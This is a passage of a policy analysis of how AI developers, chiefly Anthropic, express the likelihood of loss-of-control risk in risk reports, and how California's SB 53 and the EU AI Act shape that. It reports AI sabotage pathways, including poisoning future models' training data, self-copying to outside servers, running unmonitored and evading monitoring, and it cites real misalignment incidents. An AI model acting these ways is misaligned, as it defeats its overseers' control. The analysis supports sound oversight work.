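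Experts cannot fully make up for the missing data. Jackson and colleagues note that experts struggle to give informed judgements without some evidence to start from, and that few people understand both AI and the relevant field. Murray and colleagues experimented with using AI models in place of experts, which is much cheaper. A developer who used this method to estimate loss-of-control risk, though, would be asking one AI model how far people should trust another that may share its flaws.

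A simpler option is to ask people directly how likely the final outcome is. In an online discussion of *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, one commenter guessed that this would work better than building a model from many small estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a May and June survey that asked forecasters about several large-scale harms, often under different assumptions about AI progress. Surveys like this can inform a developer's initial estimate, but they do not measure the risk from a particular model with particular safeguards.

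The event being estimated also has to be clearly defined. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that estimates of "doom" from AI depend heavily on who gives them, and that some people mean human extinction while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. An average of their answers would have no definite meaning.

Researchers proposed several other quantitative approaches in 2026. *CENTRY* (2026) defines AI risk as the expected amount of harm over a specified period, so the user has to choose a period. *R-BED* (2026) multiplies the chance of a failure, the chance that it causes harm despite the safeguards, and the severity of the harm, but states that this is not a validated way to forecast losses.

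In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing loss of control itself. They used 29 tasks to score 13 frontier models on misaligned motives, harmful capabilities and evasion of monitoring, then multiplied the three scores. They compared the results with how often each model completed a harmful task undetected in 400 simulated cases. The correlation was 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect match. It fell to 0.57 when they compared individual scenarios as well as models.

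These results suggest that the score could help a developer decide which models need closer attention, but the score is not a probability, and the simulations do not provide one. In Huang and colleagues' published examples, the instructions pushed the models towards harmful acts, so the failure rates are weak evidence of how often a model would start such an act unprompted.

### The dispute over numbers

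Supporters of numerical estimates argue that numbers make a developer's assumptions visible and let others check them later. Murray and colleagues note that a forecast of "significantly" more damage is hard to prove wrong. If the forecast is ten times as much damage and none appears, the forecasters have to look for the mistake. Numbers may also be necessary when several effects work against each other. EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* considers a future in which better AI helps people monitor other AI but is also better at evading monitoring, and argues that words alone can't settle which effect would be stronger.

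Critics reply that putting a number on a guess can make it look like a measurement. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe worried that detailed models could give a false sense of accuracy when the data behind them are poor. In most fields analysts can test a model against past disasters, but there are no past loss-of-control disasters to test against.

Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research decline to estimate the risk quantitatively or to assess how likely particular scenarios are. But they argue that society is highly unlikely to avoid a loss-of-control threat forever, which is also a claim about likelihood. The claim includes no number or date, so it avoids false precision, but no future event could show that it was wrong.

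Scoring forecasts would be less useful for the catastrophe itself than supporters hope. If a developer put the annual chance at 0.1% and the true figure were 1%, there would still be about a 90% chance of ten years passing without a disaster, and the developer would appear to have been right. Forecasts of the earlier steps are much easier to check. A developer could forecast how many unauthorised actions its staff will find in the next six months, what share of planted attempts its monitoring will catch, and how long a shutdown will take. If it gave a 10% chance to each of 20 such events and eight happened, readers would have good reason to distrust its other figures.

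The objection about false precision applies much more strongly to a single figure such as 0.1% than to a wide range with stated assumptions. Readers are unlikely to mistake "between one in two million and one in 330" for a precise measurement, though some may doubt that such a wide range is useful.

How precise an estimate must be depends on how much risk is acceptable. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that governments should act on even a 5% chance of the worst case. A rough estimate is enough to apply that standard. Similarly, if a developer had set its limit at 1% a year, the whole illustrative range would fall below it, even if the top figure tripled because the steps were related. If the limit were one in 10,000 a year, the range would extend well above and well below it, so the developer could not yet claim that the risk was acceptable.

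## What developers' published reports say about likelihood

In October 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began publishing reports on the danger from its models' own misbehaviour. It rated that danger "very low" until August 2026, when it changed the rating to "low". It gave no probability for either rating.

A risk report is the most likely place to find an estimate, because it has to include a conclusion about the risk as a whole. A framework describes a procedure, and a system card mostly reports tests of one model. Anthropic made regular risk reports part of its policy in February 2026, and GovAI hoped in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that other companies would adopt them too. Most of the evidence on how a developer's conclusions change over time therefore comes from Anthropic.

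### Verdicts based on the models' weakness

The first report was a pilot about the model Claude Opus 4. It assessed what Anthropic (2025) called sabotage risk, the risk that the model would take misaligned actions on its own initiative that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that this risk was "very low, but not completely negligible". It expected any loss of control to come about through sabotage, and treated loss of control as a somewhat narrower set of catastrophes. On that view, a catastrophic loss of control through Opus 4 could be no more likely than catastrophic sabotage.

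Anthropic supported the verdict with three claims about Opus 4:

- It was unreliable at very complex tasks, especially if it had to work alone for more than tens of minutes.
- It could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks during such tasks.
- It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one interaction to the next.

The first two claims concern capability, and they also support the third, because Opus 4 would probably have revealed a secret goal if it had been pursuing one. In one test, Anthropic gave it an ordinary task and a harmful side task to complete without getting caught. When Opus 4 reasoned in writing before acting, it could not avoid mentioning the side task. Anthropic cautioned that better prompting might have shown it to be more capable.

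The pilot also explained that it gave no number because Anthropic's staff did not think they understood the pathways to catastrophe well enough to agree on a precise probability. That is a good reason not to publish a figure such as 0.3%, but a weaker one for leaving "very low" undefined, since people who disagree about a precise figure can often agree on a range.

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic published a *Sabotage Risk Report* on a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic judged the risk "very low but not negligible", for similar reasons. It argued that its training methods were unlikely to produce a model with consistent dangerous goals, that its tests had found no such goals in Opus 4.6, and that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide them from those tests. It also argued that the model was too limited at secret reasoning and long-term planning to do anything ambitious under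 the existing safeguards.

Some of the evidence for this argument is less precise than it looks. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.5 score the tasks used to train Opus 4.6 from 0 to 100 on how far each might encourage power-seeking. The scoring failed to run on a few tasks, and none of the others scored above 18. But Anthropic doesn't say how these scores relate to the probability of sabotage. When it repeated the exercise for its next major model, it used an early version of that model as the judge, and the highest score was again no more than 18. A model with hidden goals would be a poor judge of its own training, although this time staff also reviewed every task that scored above 5.

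Later in February, Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026), which covered all its models. The report repeated the verdict on sabotage and gave verdicts on three other dangers. It put the risk from automated research at "very low" and the risk from new kinds of chemical and biological weapons at "low", with substantial uncertainty. The evaluator METR found in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support its verdict on automated research.

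The February report divided sabotage into eight pathways, such as poisoning the training data of future models, and graded the safeguards on each as strong, moderate or weak. It made few numerical predictions. In one, Anthropic thought that a model deliberately doing poor safety research was unlikely to more than quadruple the time needed for any particular experiment or safeguard. Staff could in principle check this by having people redo a sample of the work.

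### A better-behaved model with a higher risk

It was harder to argue that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to a small group of customers in April 2026, was too weak to pose much risk. In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the model appeared to be the best-aligned it had released. The company still judged the risk to be "very low, but higher than for previous models".

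These two findings are compatible because Anthropic separately assessed how likely the model was to attempt a harmful action and how likely an attempt was to succeed despite monitoring and security. It gave no numbers for either, so the figures in this example are invented. If an older model had a 2% chance of attempting serious sabotage in a year, and an attempt had a 5% chance of success, the risk of successful sabotage would be 0.1%. If its successor were half as likely to try but four times as likely to succeed, the risk would double to 0.2%.

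Anthropic also changed its grades for individual safeguards between February and April. The table shows the grades for three pathways closely related to control. "Restraint" is how much reassurance Anthropic took from the model's apparent lack of inclination to do harm, and "monitoring" is how much it took from the main checks on each pathway.

| Pathway | Restraint, February | Restraint, April | Monitoring, February | Monitoring, April |
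|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning the training data of future models | Strong | Moderate | Moderate | Weak |
| Copying itself to outside computers and running there | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Weak |
| Running unmonitored inside Anthropic for a sustained period | Moderate | Weak | Weak | Weak |

Four of the six grades fell and none rose. The comparison is a little rough, because Anthropic divided the safeguards differently in April. For the third pathway, for example, it added a separate "moderate" grade for the model's lack of inclination to use such a position for harm. Still, the grades show that Anthropic adjusted its reasoning to the model it was assessing. A reader who saw only the words "very low" would not know that Anthropic now had less confidence in several of its defences.

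Anthropic had also argued that earlier models had been widely used without showing signs of consistent dangerous goals, so a similar successor probably lacked them too. It gave this argument less weight than before because Mythos Preview was so much more capable than Opus 4.6. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* called the argument weak and noted that Anthropic had conceded this.

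The AI safety organisation Redwood Research questioned another part of the case, Anthropic's view that its tests would probably have detected a consistently misaligned Mythos Preview. Redwood's post also suggested that models at this level were unlikely to cause a catastrophe, whatever the tests showed. If so, "very low" could be right even though the tests did little to establish it. That would be a problem for later reports, because the tests will matter more as models become more dangerous.

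### Which catastrophe the verdicts concern

Anthropic's conclusions concern much more extreme events than SB 53 does. Its February report used "catastrophic risk" for harms such as threats to human existence or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. An accident that killed 60 people could count as a catastrophe under SB 53 but would fall far short of Anthropic's description.

Anthropic concentrated on sabotage that might raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more. That could mean a rise from 2% to 3%, or one from 20% to 30%, which is ten times as large. The report gave no starting figure, so readers cannot tell how much additional danger Anthropic had in mind. Nobody could observe the increase directly, but they could observe some of the steps towards it, such as a model copying itself to an outside server.

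Anthropic's February and April reports assessed the likelihood of somewhat different events. The February verdict was about "catastrophic outcomes", and the report included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations. The April verdict was about "significantly harmful outcomes", which sounds broader, but the report excluded models' honest mistakes. Anthropic wrote that the risk was higher than for previous models, but readers of the two reports cannot tell how much of the increase came from the new model and how much from the new definition.

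A smaller change in wording may matter more for likelihood. In both reports, Anthropic considered what would happen if companies routinely let AI models do important technical work with very little oversight. In February it wrote that the harm it was worried about would then be "highly plausible", which committed it to a view of how likely the harm would become. In April it wrote only that the likelihood would be "higher", which would be true even if it rose from one in a million to two in a million.

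A model copying itself to an outside server is the pathway that best fits the ordinary meaning of losing control, and the April report came close to estimating its likelihood. With the sandboxing or blocking monitors that Anthropic used for very autonomous work, any given attempt was "somewhat unlikely to succeed". That describes an observable event, though "somewhat unlikely" could mean a 40% chance of success. Anthropic thought a successful escape would probably do limited damage, and said the safety benefit of catching the model in the act arguably outweighed the harm if it got away. A company with that view can think an escape fairly likely and still give a reassuring overall verdict.

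### From "very low" to "low"

In the executive summary of the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that its assessment of alignment risk "remains that risk is low". On 25 June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected "low" to "very low" to match a later section of the card. A reader could not have spotted the mistake from the phrase alone. If the two sections had given numbers, such as 3% and 0.3%, someone might have noticed the mismatch sooner.

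Anthropic based its risk verdict for Claude Opus 5 largely on its previous verdict, for Fable 5. In its *System Card* (24 July 2026), the company said that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5, which it had assessed as posing very low alignment risk, and that Opus 5 showed no new alignment problems. *Claude Opus 5*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes the verdict for Opus 5 as "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview". Relying on the comparison is a reasonable way to save effort, but any error in the assessment of Fable 5 would carry over to Opus 5.

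Three weeks later, on 14 August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reported that Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic kept the new grade in the system card for its next models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, assessing the risk of catastrophic harm as "low rather than very low" because the incidents had increased its uncertainty.

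Mowshowitz went through the August report claim by claim in thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*. By that account, Anthropic defined the risk as the total harm to expect from its models' misalignment after safeguards. It then divided misalignment into three kinds:

- misalignment that Anthropic already knows about
- unknown, severe misalignment that appears across a wide range of situations
- unknown, severe misalignment that appears only in particular situations

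For each kind, the risk is the probability that it exists, multiplied by the harm it would do and the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. This is a sound structure for a numerical estimate, but Anthropic used verbal ratings instead of numbers. For example, it considered the second kind "very unlikely" and thought that safeguards were "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from it.

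Multiplying probabilities expressed in words gives very loose results. One reader might take "very unlikely" to mean a 0.1% chance that the misalignment exists and "somewhat likely" to mean a 75% chance that the safeguards work, which gives a 0.025% chance that the misalignment exists and the safeguards fail. Another might take the same words to mean 5% and 55%, which gives a 2.25% chance, 90 times as high. Both would have followed the argument correctly. Mowshowitz also disputes that the safeguards are somewhat likely to work, because a company is unlikely to have already guarded against misalignment it has not detected. If the safeguards had only a 10% chance of working, the second reader's figure would double to 4.5%.

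Anthropic's own claims implied a "very low" risk, but it raised the grade "in an abundance of caution". An estimate should include the chance that the argument behind it is wrong, so such a change is less optional than the phrase makes it sound. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the risk is 0.01% if Anthropic's argument is sound and 2% if it isn't. The overall risk is about 0.11% with 95% confidence in the argument, and about 0.41% with 80% confidence. In both cases, almost all the risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. An incident that reduces confidence in the argument should therefore raise the estimate, even if it reveals nothing new about the models' goals.

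Mowshowitz agrees with the "low" grade, but has several objections to the reasoning:

- The eight pathways are a poor test of unforeseen dangers, because Anthropic designed its safeguards with those pathways in mind.
- The report concentrates on deliberate harm, while in OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face much of the damage was incidental to what the models were trying to do.
- Anthropic relies on noticing misbehaviour, yet it had overlooked unintended internet access during one of its own tests until it went back through old records.
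- The report gives no good reason to expect that an escaped model would do limited damage.

Anthropic has since acknowledged that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment as severe as the incidents revealed, and says it has added tests for this behaviour. This weakens one of the main reasons for the earlier "very low" verdicts, the assumption that the company would probably have seen warning signs. Anthropic also argues that a copy of a model running elsewhere would struggle to sustain itself and turn its position into major harm. That argument is likely to be less persuasive for stronger models than it was for Mythos Preview.

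### The reports against the four tests

The table lists Anthropic's verdicts in order. "Compliance framework" means the document Anthropic published in December 2025 to meet legal requirements such as those in SB 53, and "company policy" means its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy.

| Date | Models | Event | Likelihood given | Evidence shown | Written under |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Opus 4 | Misaligned actions that contribute to a later catastrophe | "Very low, but not completely negligible" | Limited skills, no consistent dangerous goals found, some monitoring | Company policy, as practice |
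| February 2026, two reports | Opus 4.6; the second also covers other models | As above | "Very low but not negligible" | As above, with experience of earlier models | Company policy |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Misaligned actions that enable significant harm | "Very low, but higher than for previous models" | Separate cases on attempts and on safeguards | Company policy |
| June 2026 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | "Alignment risk" | "Low", corrected to "very low" | System card tests | Company policy and compliance framework |
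| July 2026 | Opus 5 | "Alignment risk" | "Very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview" | Comparison with Fable 5 | Company policy |
| August 2026 | Current models, including one for internal use only | Expected catastrophic harm from misalignment after safeguards | "Low" | A chain of claims about misalignment and safeguards, and recent incidents | Company policy |
| After August 2026 | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Catastrophic harm from "alignment risks" | "Low rather than very low" | The August report and recent incidents | System card, following the August report |

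The reports do worst on the first two tests, because none of their overall verdicts specifies a period or an event that an outsider could observe. The period matters because the risk over six months can differ greatly from the risk over the whole time a model is in use. Readers might assume that each of Anthropic's verdicts holds until the next one, since Anthropic plans to publish a risk report every three to six months. "Very low" is less than "low", but the reports don't state how large a risk either term means.

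Another problem with the August definition is that it combines probability and severity in one grade. This gives it the same weakness as the single score in the Code's example, unless Anthropic separated the two in its confidential Model Report.

The reports do far better on the third test, showing the evidence, than the short California summary imagined earlier. They run to dozens of pages, and the August report runs to 186. They describe tests that went badly as well as tests that succeeded. The February report disclosed that automatic monitors did not cover every internal use of the models, and that nobody had tested the monitoring system end to end. The April report listed errors in training, monitoring, evaluation and security that would be unacceptable for more capable models. Anthropic removed some passages to protect security and commercial secrets, so outsiders cannot check everything.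 They can still follow most of the argument and disagree with particular steps, as Mowshowitz did.

The fourth test is whether the text would have been different if the evidence had been different. Anthropic's text did eventually change with the evidence. The April report added a warning that the risk had risen, and the August report changed the grade. But the grade was slow to change, staying at "very low" from October 2025 to July 2026 while the models went from failing at tasks longer than tens of minutes to doing work that would take a specialist days. Either the risk started low enough in the "very low" range to rise without leaving it, or the label was too broad to reflect the change. The reports don't define "very low", so readers can't tell which.

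Anthropic could have made this easier to judge by committing in advance to results that would change the grade. In the April report's section on observations that could change the assessment, Anthropic warned that key findings might not apply to a later model if training changed, and wrote that it would likely redo the analysis for training runs that could plausibly change its verdict. It did not name a result, such as a certain number of undetected attempts in a test, that would change the grade from "very low" to "low".

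Each of these reports is specific to its developer. A competitor could not publish the February discussion of the eight pathways without making false statements about its own models and monitoring. But the sentence that most people will read, "the overall risk is very low," could appear in any company's report.

### Other developers

Other companies' frameworks contain less on likelihood. Google DeepMind's framework, as Delaney and colleagues quote it, describes mitigations for important internal uses where there is a "significant risk of the model undermining human control". OpenAI states in its framework that safeguards need to withstand both malicious people and misaligned models. Both companies recognise the danger in general terms, but these passages give no indication of how likely it is.

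This fits with SaferAI's finding that none of the 12 frameworks it studied, including those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta, gave probability scores for its risk scenarios. A company can leave likelihood out of its framework's procedure and still discuss it in a system card, so the frameworks alone don't establish whether developers report likelihood. Anthropic's compliance framework, for example, is very different from its risk reports.

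Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* announces a Norwegian research centre's study of how transparent and verifiable system cards are. The study compared the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card with four earlier Anthropic cards and others from OpenAI and Google. A card can be transparent and verifiable without giving a likelihood. For example, a developer could publish every test score and conclude only that the model stayed below a capability threshold.

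A comparison of what developers say about likelihood would need to separate each card's statements of how probable loss of control is from its findings about capability and its general remarks about taking the risk seriously. It would also need to include Microsoft and Amazon, which have signed the Code, and Meta, which has not. Anthropic's record can't be assumed to represent theirs, because Anthropic has chosen to publish a kind of report that no law requires.

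### Whether the laws made a difference

SB 53 does not appear to have caused Anthropic to start stating likelihoods. If it had, the statements should have appeared, or become more informative, around January 2026. But the October 2025 and February 2026 verdicts differ only by a comma and the word "completely".

Anthropic also began this work too early for SB 53 to be the obvious cause. It completed the main draft of the pilot report on 20 August 2025, more than a month before California enacted the law. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) described the exercise as practice for obligations that might arise under the company's own policy. Although they did not give regulation as a reason, they may also have had it in mind, since the EU had published the Code in July and SB 53 was already before the Legislature.

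The later reports give similar reasons. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage report for every clearly more capable model, because it was getting harder to show that its models remained below a threshold for automating AI research and it did not want to depend on such subjective judgements. As the argument from limited capability weakened, Anthropic had to argue more directly about risk, although no law required it to.

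Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) then required regular risk reports from 24 February 2026. In its summary of the change, Anthropic (2026) describes them as reports that "quantify risk" across its deployed models, but the first one graded risk in words rather than numbers. The policy has a chapter on the reports' timing, contents, publication and external review, while SB 53 has no comparable provisions for its internal-use summary.

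SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by specific thresholds, and a footnote in the February report says Anthropic deals with those requirements in "separate compliance frameworks". Anthropic added that the report might meet some regulatory requirements but was not designed to meet them all. The system cards for Mythos Preview and for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cover tests under both the company policy and the compliance framework, so the law has clearly influenced them, though its effect is difficult to separate from the policy's.

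The August report told the public more than California requires. It discussed a model, known only as Model 2, that Anthropic was using internally and did not plan to release. The statute would have let Anthropic confine its description of the risk from an unreleased model to a confidential summary. Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of the reports, credited the company with voluntarily revealing alarming information.

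Anthropic changed the grade in August, soon after the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on these models on 2 August. The timing is weak evidence that the Commission's new power caused the change. Anthropic attributed the change to the cybersecurity incidents, which would have been a reason to revise the grade under any legal regime.

Company practice probably influenced the law. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and GovAI credits it as the first company to publish a policy of that kind. Two years later, SB 53 required large developers to publish frameworks. California cannot have copied the risk reports in the same way, because the first came out a month after the law. But Delaney and colleagues say that many recommendations in their guide to complying with internal-use reporting rules reflect assessments that developers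 such as Anthropic had already published.

Signing the Code does not explain the reports either. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all signed it by the time GovAI expressed the hope that others would follow Anthropic's example, which suggests that signing was not enough to produce a public risk report. The test covers only what the public can read, and signatories might be giving the AI Office much better estimates in confidence.

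The laws could still affect whether developers continue the practice. A company that falls behind its competitors, or dislikes the press coverage of a higher grade, may be tempted to publish less. SB 53 requires developers to follow their published frameworks and justify material changes. But Anthropic handles SB 53 through a separate compliance framework, so those requirements may not cover the risk reports promised in its voluntary policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, still includes these reports.

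### What staff say for themselves

Some Anthropic employees have given numbers that the company has not. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, was one of two internal reviewers of the 2025 pilot. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*, in September 2026 Hubinger put the risk of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%, but judged current models to be low-risk.

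Hubinger's statement does better than any of the company's verdicts on the first two tests because it names an event, a period and a probability. It does worse on the third because it gives a headline figure without 186 pages of argument to support it. It is also one person's opinion, while a company's formal verdict has to reflect the views of people who may disagree.

Anthropic's reports assess its current models, while Hubinger's figure covers all the models that any developer might build over the next ten years, including some far more capable than today's. Someone could therefore consistently believe that this year's Claude models have a one in 10,000 chance of contributing to a catastrophe and that the decade as a whole is extremely dangerous.

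The personal figure helps to interpret the company's because it suggests how large the unstated baseline might be. Suppose the baseline is a 10% chance of global catastrophe, and sabotage by a current model would raise it by half, to 15%. If the sabotage had a 1% chance of happening, it would add 0.05 percentage points to the risk, or one chance in 2,000. Many people would call a 1% chance "very low", but fewer would say the same of an additional one in 2,000 chance of global catastrophe. Anthropic does not say in its reports whether "very low" describes the chance of sabotage or the chance of catastrophe it adds.

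## Why a developer would write an estimate or a stock phrase

SB 53 penalises misleading statements by developers, not the personal opinions of their staff. Hubinger could give a number for the danger from AI in general without much legal risk to Anthropic. If the company published a probability for its own models, California could challenge it in court as a statement about catastrophic risk. The phrase "very low" would be much harder to challenge. Companies have less reason to be vague in the EU, because they can be fined for incomplete answers as well as false ones.

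### Penalties in California

SB 53's ban on false statements covers more than the documents the law requires, so it would also apply to a blog post or an interview. In the text that AGORA reproduces, a frontier developer must not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also must not mislead people about whether they are following their own frameworks.

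A large developer can face a civil penalty if it:

- makes one of these statements
- fails to publish or send a document that complies with the law
- fails to report a critical safety incident
- fails to comply with its own framework

Fines under SB 53 depend on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million each, and only California's Attorney General can bring the case. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller company that lies about catastrophic risk breaks the law but faces no fine under it.

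The statute does not explain how to count violations. If a company used the same misleading sentence in four quarterly summaries, the Attorney General could ask for up to $4 million, and the company would presumably argue that repeating one false statement is a single violation.

Either sum is tiny for the largest developers. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November. At that rate, it takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. According to the California Assembly committee's analysis, an earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, which is still less than an hour and a half of revenue. A lawsuit might worry a developer more than the penalty, because the Attorney General could use it to obtain internal emails and drafts.

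A stock phrase carries almost no legal risk under these rules. If a company truthfully writes that its model "did not reach our capability threshold", the Attorney General cannot challenge the sentence as false and would have to show that the whole document had too little detail to comply. SB 53 lists what frameworks and transparency reports must cover, but it does not specify how much detail they need.

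### Fines in the EU

The European Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, as planned. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm WSGR's summary, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A year of revenue at Anthropic's latest quarterly rate would be $68 billion, so its maximum fine would be about $2 billion, or 2,000 times California's maximum for one violation.

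A company can be liable for such a fine without having built a dangerous model. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the AI Office can demand documents, including Model Reports, and that providers face fines if they do not respond or if they supply "incomplete or misleading information". The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* points out that refusing a request is enough to incur a fine. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market, which could cost a developer far more than a fine.

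The word "incomplete" makes vagueness riskier in the EU than in California. In the earlier cloud agent example, Company B privately estimated a 4% chance of a €1 billion accident. It could call this risk "moderate" in its Model Report, and the AI Office would have trouble proving that false. But officials could then formally ask for any probabilities the company had calculated, and an answer that left out the 4% would be incomplete.

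This creates a perverse incentive not to calculate a probability. A company that fears being asked for one may prefer to estimate the risk only in words, so that it has no number to hand over. The Code allows this, although the company would still have to defend its method as state of the art.

If a company's report is vague, for example calling a risk "moderate", the AI Office will probably ask questions before imposing any fine. The European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues, in which officials discuss a provider's practices with it, the Office's "first tool of choice", and says they will continue now that the stronger powers are in force. The company can answer in confidence and may never have to change what it tells the public.

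### The argument for saying little

A cautious lawyer in California would worry first about what the company promises in its framework. A company that promises to estimate the annual probability of an escape before every release breaks the law the first time it skips the estimate, but it is hard to imagine how a company could breach a promise to "consider likelihood where appropriate". Two companies could do the same work, and only the one that had promised more would face a penalty.

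Published numbers can also conflict with a company's internal records. Suppose a developer publishes an estimate of 0.1%, but three of its researchers had put the chance nearer 2% in emails. The Attorney General could argue that the published estimate was misleading. If the developer had written "low" instead, the emails would be embarrassing but would not clearly contradict it.

A number might even be used against the developer as an admission. SB 53 covers only risks that are "foreseeable and material", and a developer that had published a 2% chance of a qualifying disaster would struggle to claim that it had thought the risk immaterial. The Legislature also found that safety will depend partly on developers taking "due care" in proportion to "the scale of the foreseeable risks". After an accident, injured people could cite the developer's figure as evidence of the scale of risk it had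 foreseen. SB 53 gives them no right to sue over a misleading report but leaves their rights under other laws intact.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argues that the law's ban on false statements gives AI companies an incentive to avoid talking about catastrophic risk, even in interviews. Large developers must address the subject in the documents that the law requires, but they can keep those documents short.

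### Why a company might publish an estimate anyway

Much of this argument fails because the ban exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. A developer that records its method, its evidence and its staff's disagreements can show that its estimate met both conditions, even if the estimate later looks far too low. In the email example, it might explain why it found the case for 0.1% stronger than the case for 2%. It could also publish the whole range, which would be safer and more informative.

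An accident also would not prove that the estimate was false, because events with a 1% chance sometimes happen. A developer would be in much more trouble if it had picked the number without any reasoning or for publicity.

This protection has limits. The statute does not define what counts as reasonable when nobody knows how to make the estimate well. The exception also protects an honest stock phrase as fully as an honest estimate, so it makes publishing a number less risky but gives developers no reason to publish one. It covers only statements, so it does not excuse a company that breaks its framework, even by an innocent mistake.

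The least burdensome strategy for a developer in California is therefore to promise little in its framework and limit any candid statements to reports that the framework does not require. Anthropic's documents fit this pattern, since its compliance framework is separate from the voluntary policy behind its risk reports. Anthropic may have had other reasons for separating them. The ban on misleading statements still applies to the voluntary reports.

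Confidentiality should make it less risky for a developer to be candid, because journalists and injured people cannot easily obtain the internal-use summary or the full Model Report. But a company that gives a careful estimate in confidence gets no public credit for it. It would be rewarded only if officials valued the estimate enough to treat the company better, for example by asking it fewer questions.

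Disclosing risk can help or hurt a developer's reputation. When Anthropic raised its risk grade in August, Mowshowitz praised it for disclosing alarming information, but it also got a headline about how it saw AI risks rising. A competitor that published nothing comparable got neither. Customers might prefer a developer that knows its own risks, or they might just associate that developer with risk.

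The Code gives developers a stronger reason to be specific, because a signatory must justify in detail why it accepts each risk, and "we consider the risk low" is not a justification. Once a company has written down the scenario, the evidence and the safety margin for the AI Office, it has done most of the work needed for an estimate, even if it reports the result as a single word.

### What happened when risk warnings became compulsory

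Companies that sell shares in the United States have faced a similar choice for decades. In 1995 Congress protected them from some shareholder lawsuits over forecasts that turned out wrong, if the forecasts came with "meaningful cautionary statements". Companies could choose whether to list their risks until 2005, when the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) required most public companies to do so in their annual reports and told them to avoid boilerplate that could apply to any company.

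*Carrot or Stick?* (Nelson and Pritchard, 2014) compared 181 companies that were likely to face shareholder lawsuits with 112 that were not, using annual reports from 1996 to 2010. When warnings were voluntary, the companies at high risk of lawsuits wrote longer ones, revised them more each year and used more readable language. Their median warning grew from 265 words in 1996 to 6,602 in 2010. The low-risk group's median never passed 600 words before the mandate. It rose sharply in 2005 but usually stayed below half the high-risk group's.

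To measure copying, Nelson and Pritchard split each text into overlapping sequences of three words. They counted the sequences that appeared in both this year's text and last year's, then divided by the number that appeared in either. Two identical texts score 1. Texts by two different companies scored 0.02 on average. A typical company's text, compared with its own previous version, scored 0.61 in the high-risk group and 0.77 in the low-risk group.

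The low-risk group's score fell in 2005, when the mandate required those companies to write new sections, and soon returned to its old level. Their text was now longer, but they mostly copied it from year to year.

Copied text may still be useful, because a risk that has not changed may not need a new description. Nelson and Pritchard also checked whether investors could learn anything about the future from the warnings. Before the mandate, longer warnings were associated with more volatile share prices over the following year among high-risk companies but not low-risk ones, after allowing for other differences between companies. After the mandate, longer warnings were associated with greater volatility in both groups, and the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant. The law seems to have led companies that had volunteered little to disclose some useful information.

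The voluntary period weakens the argument that liability leads to vagueness. The companies facing the greatest risk from lawsuits disclosed the most, because the 1995 law protected them in return for meaningful warnings. California's good-faith exception does not tie protection to meaningful warnings in this way. The state could protect an estimate from penalties only if the developer specified an event and a period and explained the evidence, which would make a vague verdict riskier to publish.

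The mandate also had an effect that the SEC had not planned. Huang, Shen and Zang (2018), in *The Unintended Benefit of the Risk Factor Mandate of 2005*, point out that compulsory warnings could give companies' forecasts the same legal protection as voluntary ones. Companies that had previously avoided risk warnings then published more forward-looking statements, according to a summary by HKUST (2022), the Hong Kong university where two of the three work. The warnings therefore helped investors even where the text was dull, because they made managers more willing to make forecasts elsewhere. SB 53 is less likely to have this effect, since filing a report does not protect a developer's other statements.

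### What judges and regulators accepted

Congress intended to deny protection to boilerplate. Cazier, McMullin and Treu read the rulings in 144 shareholder lawsuits in which a judge had decided whether a company's warnings were adequate, for a 2018 draft of *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (2021).

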